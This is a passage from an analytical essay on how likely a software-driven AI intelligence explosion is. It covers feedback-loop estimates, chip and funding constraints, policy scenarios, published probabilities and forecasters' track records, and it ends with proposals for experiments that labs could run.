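On these figures, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. But several of the inputs could easily be wrong by enough to matter:

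| Change to the calculation | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add half as much capability as assumed | 31% | 9% |
| The real gain was twofold, not fourfold | 15% | 4% |
| The whole gain came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |
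| The gain was twelvefold over the same 16 points | 15% | 17% |

The tenfold figure is Ho's best guess for efficiency growth. Changing only that figure would make the current feedback strong enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI has rapidly increased the compute it uses for internal coding agents. This would lower the return to research, so the feedback would need to be stronger.

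The link from algorithms to capability rests on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as extra training compute, which is doubtful if many of those algorithms help only at large scale.

The fourfold gain is probably the weakest input. It comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Opus 4.8, a different model. It also measures only help with people's work, which is one part of research effort. If labour and experiments matter equally, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles total effort, which gives 4% per point. Even Cotra's tenfold gain would raise total effort only 3.2-fold, or 7% to 8% per point.

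An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase, if early coding tools helped little and the latest models help a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to become more valuable as models improve, just as going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The reported twelvefold gain may reflect this, but the internal models behind it presumably score higher than Opus 4.8. If they were 26 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average gain would be only about 10% per point.

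Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the same number, based on what labs spend. By their estimate, a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to having about 16–35% more automated researchers. If running those researchers accounted for a tenth of a lab's research spending, a point would raise total research effort by only about 1.5–3%. For a point to raise it by 15%, they would have to account for at least half of that spending.

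Labs don't publish that share, but it is clearly growing. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. That is about $600,000 over a working year at list prices, which may be well above OpenAI's costs. But experiments take up a large part of research budgets, so the share is probably still well below half.

The newer evidence makes a strong feedback loop more plausible than it looked in September, but doesn't establish one, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved without measuring how much each improvement helped with the next.

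### Fast progress can mislead

Burtsev explains why the speed of progress is a poor test of whether the loop amplifies itself. The test is whether the reproduction number exceeds one, and that number depends on three things:

reproduction number = gain × share of the gain that gets through ÷ increase in difficulty

The middle term covers everything between a useful AI contribution and a better model, such as checking the work, finding chips for experiments and building the results into the next system. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, and 60% of that benefit reaches the next model, while the remaining problems get harder, which reduces productivity by 5%. The number is 0.10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.05, or 1.2, so each improvement leads to a larger one. If only 40% of the benefit reaches the next model, perhaps because people can't check AI's work fast enough, the number falls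 to 0.8 and successive improvements get smaller.

This formula doesn't include how much research a lab does, so in Burtsev's basic model, a lab that triples its staff and chips makes faster progress but keeps the same reproduction number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop amplifies itself. A one-time gain from AI could also double a lab's pace without causing any further acceleration.

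A self-amplifying loop also doesn't have to look fast. Just above the threshold, each improvement leads, months later, to one that is only slightly larger, so progress may look like an ordinary good year. The lab may have been past the threshold for several generations of models before benchmark scores clearly start rising faster.

A feedback loop that runs through the whole industry may also not show up in a single lab's figures. Suppose there are two labs, and each improvement at one leads to another 0.8 times as large at the same lab and one 0.3 times as large at its competitor, which copies the idea or buys the model. Each lab alone is below the threshold of 1, but the two together are above it because each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much further improvement across both.

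METR mainly compares the pace before October 2025 with the pace since. That can reveal a speed-up, but we would need estimates of the gain and the difficulty over several generations of models to tell whether the loop is amplifying itself.

### Is mathematics a preview?

In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam published a sceptical essay titled *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* The question is fair, because coding figures had been rising for more than a year with much less visible effect on overall progress. METR's results partly explain this, because some of the acceleration was in models that the public couldn't yet use. A doubling at one company is still much smaller than the speedup needed to make years of progress in months.

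The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be much more cautious about the pace of AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains how he changed his mind over three months and came to forecast superintelligence by 2030. He cites METR's results and the rise from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic, but puts particular weight on mathematics. In 2024 AI models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By late 2026 they had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours.

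Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research may need them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things as well as solve problems, whereas AI companies mostly want whatever makes their models better, even if nobody knows why it works. Patel also cites a discussion with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI is already very good at making such connections.

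This is a good reason to expect AI to find many improvements that people have missed. But checking a formal proof takes very little computing power, while testing whether a new training method works at full scale can take many chips and weeks.

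## How do chip production, money and political decisions enter the estimate?

A software intelligence explosion is defined as happening on a fixed stock of chips, but real companies keep buying more. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that rate, it would grow more than fivefold during the 17 months that Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up takes. So a forecast of what will actually happen needs assumptions about chips, the money to buy them, and whether anyone will stop the work.

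### The slower loops

Chan and colleagues note that AI already helps to design better chips, which can add to its own computing power, and that it might later speed up robotics enough to automate chip production. AI also earns money for its owner, who can spend it on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this feedback loop can run through one company's revenue as well as through the whole economy, and that it is clearly already running in individual companies.

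Both loops are much slower than the software loop, where even a full training run takes only months. A new chip design usually takes a few years to reach mass production. A new chip factory takes years to build, and then more time to reach full output. So in a software explosion lasting a year or two, nearly all the new chips would come from designs and factories planned before it began. A rich lab could get chips sooner by outbidding its competitors, but that only redistributes existing chips.

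### Adding the loops together

The 2026 working paper by Davidson and colleagues models how these loops combine. Research in one sector, such as software, makes research in others, such as hardware, more productive. Research in both sectors also raises economic output, part of which funds more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, meaning that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

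Suppose a dollar of AI work brings back 60 cents through better algorithms, 25 cents through better chips, and 20 cents through sales of other goods and services. None of these could sustain an explosion alone. With only the 60 cents, the first dollar leads to another 60 cents, then 36 cents, and so on, for a total of $2.50. But together the three bring back $1.05, so each round is bigger than the last and the total has no limit.

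This arithmetic also explains why growth rises so steeply near the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double steady growth, and automating 13% would make it explosive. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to chip research have diminished slowly. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years.

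Thirteen percent sounds much too low, because machines have taken over far more than 13% of the work people did in 1800 and growth didn't explode. The figure is based on the assumption that an automated task keeps its share of total spending however cheap it gets, so it leaves out the Baumol effect. Farming, for example, shrank to a small part of rich economies once machines made food cheap.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the six-year simulation also ignores such bottlenecks. They find explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, much as Tadepalli found for AI research. They also warn that an economy barely past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity. Their model gives good reason to think that several weak loops can add up to a strong one, but I don't put much weight on the 13% or the six years.

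### Who pays for the chips?

Capital spending is growing quickly too. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. Their 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, so this would be a rise of about 80%. Computing power can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year.

Another three years at that rate would take the four companies' spending above $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the US economy. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050. Cunningham and colleagues add that both electricity and capital could run short, and that the economy may not grow fast enough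 to keep paying for AI research.

AI could raise that last limit by making the whole economy more productive, but there is little sign of this yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) reports that AI investment accounts for a large share of US economic growth. This doesn't show that the economy-wide loop is working, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

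AI labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still pays for most of their spending. Investors can therefore increase a lab's budget after an impressive model, long before customers pay for it, or cut the budget after a disappointing one even though the technology is still improving.

Investors may also become more cautious as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests they will prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before continuing. At the current growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a tenfold expansion takes just under two years. If building and checking took three years instead, growth would fall to about 2.2-fold a year. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected compute to stop growing fivefold a year within about two years,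 and thought it probably already had.

### More chips can carry a weak software loop

The stalling lab described earlier, with λ at 1 and β at 1.25, slows down with a fixed stock of chips, but new chips would let it run more AI researchers. The table shows the lab's pace as a multiple of its starting pace, assuming its efficiency is doubling once a year when automation begins.

| Years since automation | Chips fixed | Chips double every 7 months | Chips double every 7 months, then stop growing after year 2 |
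|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 6.5 | 1.7 |

If the stock of chips keeps growing, progress speeds up until the extra researchers only just make up for ideas getting harder to find. That happens when λ times the growth rate of chips equals (β − λ) times the growth rate of efficiency. In this example, efficiency ends up growing four times as fast as the stock of chips, at about 6.9 times its starting pace. Many people would call that an explosion, although it doesn't meet Tadepalli's definition.

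For the first two years, the last two columns are identical. Someone watching the lab speed up then couldn't tell from its pace alone that the software loop was too weak to continue without new chips. The drop after year 2 would be even steeper if many of the lab's algorithms only helped in ever-larger training runs. The runaway lab, by contrast, would keep accelerating on the chips it had. So a forecaster who thinks r is well above 1 can worry less about chip supply than a forecaster who thinks r is close to 1.

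### Stopping it, slowing it or hurrying it

Political decisions can affect any of these loops. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assessed nine arguments against explosive economic growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strongly governments would regulate AI. Cunningham and colleagues now give political barriers more weight, partly because the Trump administration, which had earlier taken a hands-off approach, reacted to Claude Mythos.

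Local opposition is already stopping some data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years. That $85 billion is a little over a tenth of what the four big companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and developers may build elsewhere. Such cancellations would mainly slow the hardware loop, because a lab could still automate its research on the chips it already has.

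Chan and colleagues suggest more direct controls, such as pausing particular research workloads in data centres or limiting how much AI capabilities can rise in a given period. A limit of two years' progress per year, if governments could enforce it everywhere, would rule out Forethought's three years of progress in one. Enforcement would be difficult because competitors would want proof that nobody was cheating.

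A pause could also make a later explosion faster. If governments stopped automated research for a year but companies kept adding chips at the current rate, a lab would restart with 3.3 times as many. Its software would then improve 3.3 times as fast as with the old stock if λ is 1, or 1.8 times as fast if λ is 0.5. To avoid this, a pause would have to cover chips as well.

Competition can hasten or delay an intelligence explosion. Companies and states may skip safety checks to stay ahead, which would hasten it. But Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use an explosion to turn a small military lead into a decisive one, so rivals might threaten or attack that state first. An attack on data centres could delay an explosion by years. Chan and colleagues also worry that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. If the favourite were already in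 the lead, the rules might affect who controlled an explosion but hardly change its probability.

### Probabilities under stated policies

Because policy matters so much, a forecaster should estimate the chance of an explosion under each of several policies before combining them. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Policy until 2036 | Chance of this policy | Chance of an explosion by 2036 under it | Contribution to the total |
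|---|---|---|---|
| No binding limits | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Limits on new data centres only | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Enforced international limits on automated research | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Governments fund a race | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |

The total is about 34%, but that number alone is of little use to a government choosing between a race, where the chance is 50%, and enforced limits, where it is 5%. The separate rows also let readers who agree about the technology but disagree about politics change only the second column.

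The third column should give the chance of an explosion if governments adopted the policy. This can differ from how often explosions occur in futures where the policy is in place, because governments are most likely to impose strict limits when an explosion already looks close. Explosions might then be more common in futures with strict limits even though the limits make them less likely, just as large fires draw more fire engines and also tend to do more damage.

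Forecasts can also change the policies they depend on. For example, a government might act only if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of an intelligence explosion above 20%. If acting would lower the chance from 40% to 10%, a forecast of 40% would prompt action and so be too high, while a forecast of 10% would prompt no action and so be too low. No single figure would be right, but the forecaster could correctly give the chance as 40% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts.

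A forecast can also help cause what it predicts. Davidson and colleagues describe how AI labs invested heavily in chips because they extrapolated the trend linking training compute to better models, and how those chips then helped the trend continue. Publishing a high probability of an intelligence explosion could have a similar effect if it led investors to buy more chips, or a government to try to reach one first.

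## What probabilities have been given, and how far can they be trusted?

Published probabilities for an intelligence explosion and closely related events range from 0.2% to over 70%. They vary partly because people disagree and partly because the estimates are for different events. Some are for AI taking over AI research, some for what would follow, and some for a burst of fast progress before a deadline. The evidence gives little support for near-certainty either way, but we can't tell from it whether 20% or 60% is closer to the truth.

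Forecasters have multiplied the chances of successive steps, run a model many times with different inputs, or relied on their own judgement.

### Multiplying the steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, took a prediction by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and split it into three steps:

1. Within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
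2. Those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, until they are far more intelligent than people.
3. The world changes beyond recognition, which Vinge called the Singularity.

Each step requires the one before, so the chance of the Singularity is the chance of step 1, times the chance of step 2 given step 1, times the chance of step 3 given step 2. Nielsen asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend, rather than arguing for particular ones. He chose 10–90% for steps 1 and 2, and 20–90% for step 3. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and the high ends just over 70%. Narrower ranges, for a more moderate person, gave roughly 1% to 50%.

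Only steps 1 and 2 are needed for an intelligence explosion. Without step 3, Nielsen's wider ranges give 1% to 81%.

Nielsen refused to go below 10% for any step because people are usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Nielsen argued that someone would need a deep insight into how thinking works, which nobody yet had, to put the probability of human-level AI at 1%.

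One reader worried that this reasoning would assign a sizable probability to anything we know little about, such as a teacup in orbit. Nielsen replied that specific knowledge can justify a very low number. For example, a teapot orbiting Saturn would have had to travel on one of very few spacecraft, all with strict weight limits. Nobody has an equally strong argument against an intelligence explosion.

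Another reader objected that the answer depends on how many steps Nielsen chose. If he had split step 3 in two and given each half 20–90%, the range for step 3 would have become 4–81%. Nielsen replied, correctly, that splitting a step can't change its probability, because the halves must multiply back to the original. But the reader was right that the ranges depend on the number of steps, so a long list of conditions can make an explosion look unlikely just because it is long. If no step may go above 90%, the highest possible answer is 73% with three steps, 53% with six and 35% with ten.

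The result also depends on how the steps are related. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to each of five things an explosion needs: high enough returns to research, enough chips for experiments, AI that can take over the remaining tasks, short enough training runs, and nobody stopping the work.

| How the five conditions are related | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| They all hold or all fail together | 80% |
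| Each has a 95% chance in half of possible worlds and 65% in the other half | 44% |
| They are independent | 33% |
| Exactly one fails in every possible future | 0% |

Some of these conditions probably hold or fail together. Very capable AI researchers could more easily manage with fewer chips and take over difficult tasks. Other conditions may work against each other, since faster progress gives governments more reason to stop it. Nielsen's formula accounts for these dependencies, but only if the forecaster estimates the probability of each step assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

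A chain of steps can also leave out other routes to the same event. Nielsen's chain starts with human-level computers, but an AI that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else might also set off an explosion. If a chain gives 33%, and there is a 20% chance of an explosion by another route when the chain fails, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.20, or about 46%.

### Running a model many times

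Tadepalli tested the two conditions for a lasting acceleration, that AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both improve fast enough. The simulation has six uncertain inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in AI efficiency | 2.5-fold | 1.5- to 7.5-fold | 45% |
| Yearly growth in research staff | 2.4-fold | 1.9- to 3.2-fold | 11% |
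| Remaining human work automated by each doubling of the time horizon | 60% | 30–73% | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 46% | 31–71% | 1% |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 131 days | 107–161 days | Close to 0% |

A computer picked a random value for each input, checked both conditions, and repeated this 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of these draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%.

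The last column shows how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if we knew that one input exactly. Knowing the growth in efficiency would remove 45%, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

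The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The central estimate for the efficiency condition is a return of 1.07, close to the threshold of one. A wide range around a central estimate that close to the threshold will give something like 50%, so the draws were bound to split fairly evenly.

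Tadepalli's result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Three of the four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli averaged are between 2.5- and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, from Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments, is only about 9% a year, because it leaves out algorithms that save more compute in larger training runs. Without the fourth estimate, the efficiency condition would hold in about 70% of draws instead of 56%. With only that estimate, the return would be about 0.1 and almost no draws would produce an explosion.

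The gains that don't depend on scale may be the ones that matter once training runs stop growing, so the low estimate can't be dismissed as an outlier. The four estimates reflect a disagreement about what to measure, which averaging would treat as ordinary measurement error.

Tadepalli's measure of research effort has a similar problem. The central value is based only on staff. If it also included experimental compute, the efficiency condition would hold in only about 29% of draws. Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which gave a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year after automation, also depends heavily on ranges they chose.

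Wider ranges can't make up for something missing from the model. Tadepalli's has no experimental compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two attempts to measure how badly labs need it gave opposite answers. Someone might reasonably give even odds to a different model, in which a shortage of experimental compute prevents any lasting acceleration. The combined figure is then 0.5 × 49% + 0.5 × 0%, or about 25%. (The chance of a large but temporary burst might fall much less.)

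Other omissions, such as superhuman research judgement, could raise the figure. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% weight to Tadepalli's model, 30% to the compute-shortage model, and 20% to a third model in which superhuman judgement leads to an explosion 90% of the time. The overall probability of an explosion is then about 43%. Only one number in this calculation comes from the simulation, and the forecaster has to judge the rest.

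The range for efficiency growth also allows only for errors in measuring past growth, not for changes in how research works once AI does it. A range for future growth should be wider, which would push the share of explosions even closer to 50%.

### Asking for judgements

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, along with *Takeoff Forecast*, which predicts how quickly AI would improve after automating research. *Takeoff Forecast* says it uses intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

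Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated a roughly 50% chance that a software intelligence explosion is feasible, meaning one that adds more than about five years' worth of algorithmic progress. His original calculation gave a ratio above one, the threshold for acceleration. After a reader found a mistake, the corrected ratio was about 0.9, just below the threshold. Greenblatt also came to think that better algorithms increase AI's research output much more than he had assumed, which would double the ratio to about 1.8. Because plausible versions of the calculation fall on both sides of the threshold, 50% is a fair summary. But it isn't independent support for Tadepalli's 49%, because both rely on similar estimates of how fast algorithms have improved and research staff have grown.

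In a small pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on other subjects, about a tripling in the pace of AI progress. The exact question was whether effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

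This event is not quite the same as an intelligence explosion. Extra spending on chips could in principle cause it, although both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute unlikely. The deadline also rules out many late explosions. If progress kept to its 2018–2024 pace until the middle of 2028, it would have to be nine times as fast for the rest of that year to count.

The forecasters also gave probabilities assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. This suggests that much of the gap between the groups was about how good AI would get, rather than what would happen next. The experts did think a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical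 even then.

With so few people, one or two different answers could noticeably change a median. METR also found signs that participants interpreted the question in different ways. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, but the superforecasters were split on this.

### Views without numbers

Some researchers have collected opinions without asking for probabilities. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants in 16 interviews doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical limits. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in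 five.

The fact that 23 out of 25 people didn't reject an intelligence explosion doesn't mean its probability is 92%, since all 23 might think it possible but unlikely. The sample also wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who were willing to spend an hour on the subject may take it more seriously than those who weren't.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Each group has reasons to distrust the other. Company researchers see new models early, but they work for firms that need to impress investors, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those firms. Academics don't have those incentives, but one interviewee said anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

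Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, give no probability. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion, and that AI's help with research hasn't yet reached the necessary threshold but is probably getting close. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants in a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely the relevant scenarios are. Leaving out a number allows people who would never agree on one to agree that governments should prepare. But one reader may take "could" to mean 5% and another 60%, and nobody can later check whether the forecast was any good.

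### Forecasts of automation

Most of the forecasts that made news in late 2026 were about when AI would take over AI research. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that automation should be expected sooner, but worried that some people were overreacting. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both from earlier in the year, gave more cautious forecasts.

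| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | AI can build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | A bit below 30% |
| Lifland and colleagues | By the end of 2027, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best people without AI | Likely |
| Mowshowitz | Much the same event, in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
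| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median year 2050, if it happens |

None of these is a probability of an intelligence explosion, although an explosion could be how the broader milestones are reached so soon. The gap between the last two rows is very large. Assuming the broad milestone happens at all, the panel's median expert gave only a 25% chance that it happens by 2039. METR's report came out after the panel answered, but it would have to be very strong evidence to close a gap that large.

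Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent pace of AI progress, how much researchers say AI helps them, and the share of Anthropic's research that AI does. These methods mostly pointed to dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about the company. If Anthropic's progress is unusual or METR's estimate is too high, several of the methods will be wrong at once.

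Lifland and colleagues also used their own simulation model, which had predicted badly. They estimated from METR's report that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later.

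This update makes sense if the model is basically right, but a surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and the only alternative gave it a 30% chance. After the speed-up, their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%, because 0.8 × 0.04 is only about half of 0.2 × 0.30. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

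The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts moved a lot too:

- **Spring 2025.** Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had moved his median date for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. The other authors' medians were later.
- **December 2025.** A new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had.
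- **Early 2026.** In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.
- **August 2026.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

The sharp revision in November came less than three months later. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and few others have published their revisions so openly. But if a forecast can move by years in either direction within a few months, its exact date deserves little weight.

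### How well have forecasters done?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
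|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
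| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Not every error was in the same direction. Todd thinks his own forecast for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high. Forecasters were also mostly right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

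The five misses in the table are related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue could all be too low for much the same reason. If it had not continued, the cautious forecasts might have looked good in all three areas.

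These results are still a good reason to expect automation sooner than most people did in 2025. They might also be a reason to trust METR's experts more than its superforecasters. Another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that when experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts tend to predict more progress, and such predictions have recently been more accurate. But the events Todd scored could all happen without AI research feeding back on itself, so someone could have predicted every benchmark score correctly without knowing whether r will be above one when AI does the research.

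Epoch AI compared how well people predicted AI progress in 2025, depending on whether they expected human-level AI by 2030 or later. The two groups did about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Lifland, whose median for artificial general intelligence was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away, can therefore expect similar things of next year's models and still disagree about what those models will lead to.

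Even waiting to see whether an explosion happens would be a weak test of the forecasters. Suppose one person gives an explosion before 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. If 2036 arrives without one, that favours the first forecaster by less than two to one, since the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 50%. An explosion would favour the second forecaster by five to one, but the forecasts would no longer be useful by then.

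## Which measurements would narrow the estimate most?

Labs could measure several of the disputed quantities directly, while we can't determine from forecasters' track records whether automated research would keep accelerating. Growth in algorithmic efficiency mattered most in Tadepalli's simulation. But the simulation leaves out experimental compute, so we can't use it to estimate how much we would gain by learning whether AI researchers could manage without more chips.

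### Varying the people and the chips

Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the best way to make progress, since theory and messy historical data have already yielded much of what they can. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour as well.

For example, a lab might form 40 similar teams, half with five researchers and half with ten, and give half of each kind twice the usual compute. After six months it would compare how much training compute the teams' methods saved. If the larger teams did nearly as well with the usual compute as with double, extra thinking could largely replace experiments, and an explosion would be more likely. If extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra compute, an explosion would be less likely. The trial would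 also help separate λ from β, which can't be done with data from steady historical growth.

The measurement would occupy 300 researchers for half a year. If each cost $1 million a year, they would cost the lab $150 million, not counting chips. The teams could not share ideas with one another, and any team could get ahead by luck if it found a single idea as good as the Muon optimizer.

A survey would be much cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Unfortunately, doubling reveals very little about the ceiling on progress. The table applies the substitution formula described earlier, with equal weights and no duplicated work, to a lab that adds labour but no chips:

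| Research labour | Pace if ρ is 0 | Pace if ρ is −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 5.7 |

Neither managers' estimates nor a trial with 40 teams could reliably distinguish 1.41 from 1.38. Managers' answers might still show which input is scarcer today, although small samples and coarse questions, which METR criticised in Anthropic's staff survey, would be a problem here too.

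Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI agents in place of human teams. This would save money and let a lab multiply labour a hundredfold while keeping the experimental budget fixed. But today's agents may stall because they lack ideas rather than compute. Repeating the trial with each new model would help separate the two explanations. If newer agents kept getting further on the same budget, compute would look less like a hard limit. If every generation stalled at about the same point, and a bigger budget got them past it, the case for an explosion without more chips would be much weaker.

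### Old and new methods at the same size

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones. In a related test, a lab could compare its 2023 and 2026 training methods, using the same amount of compute for each as in its largest 2023 run. This would show how much of the measured gain in efficiency depended on growing compute.

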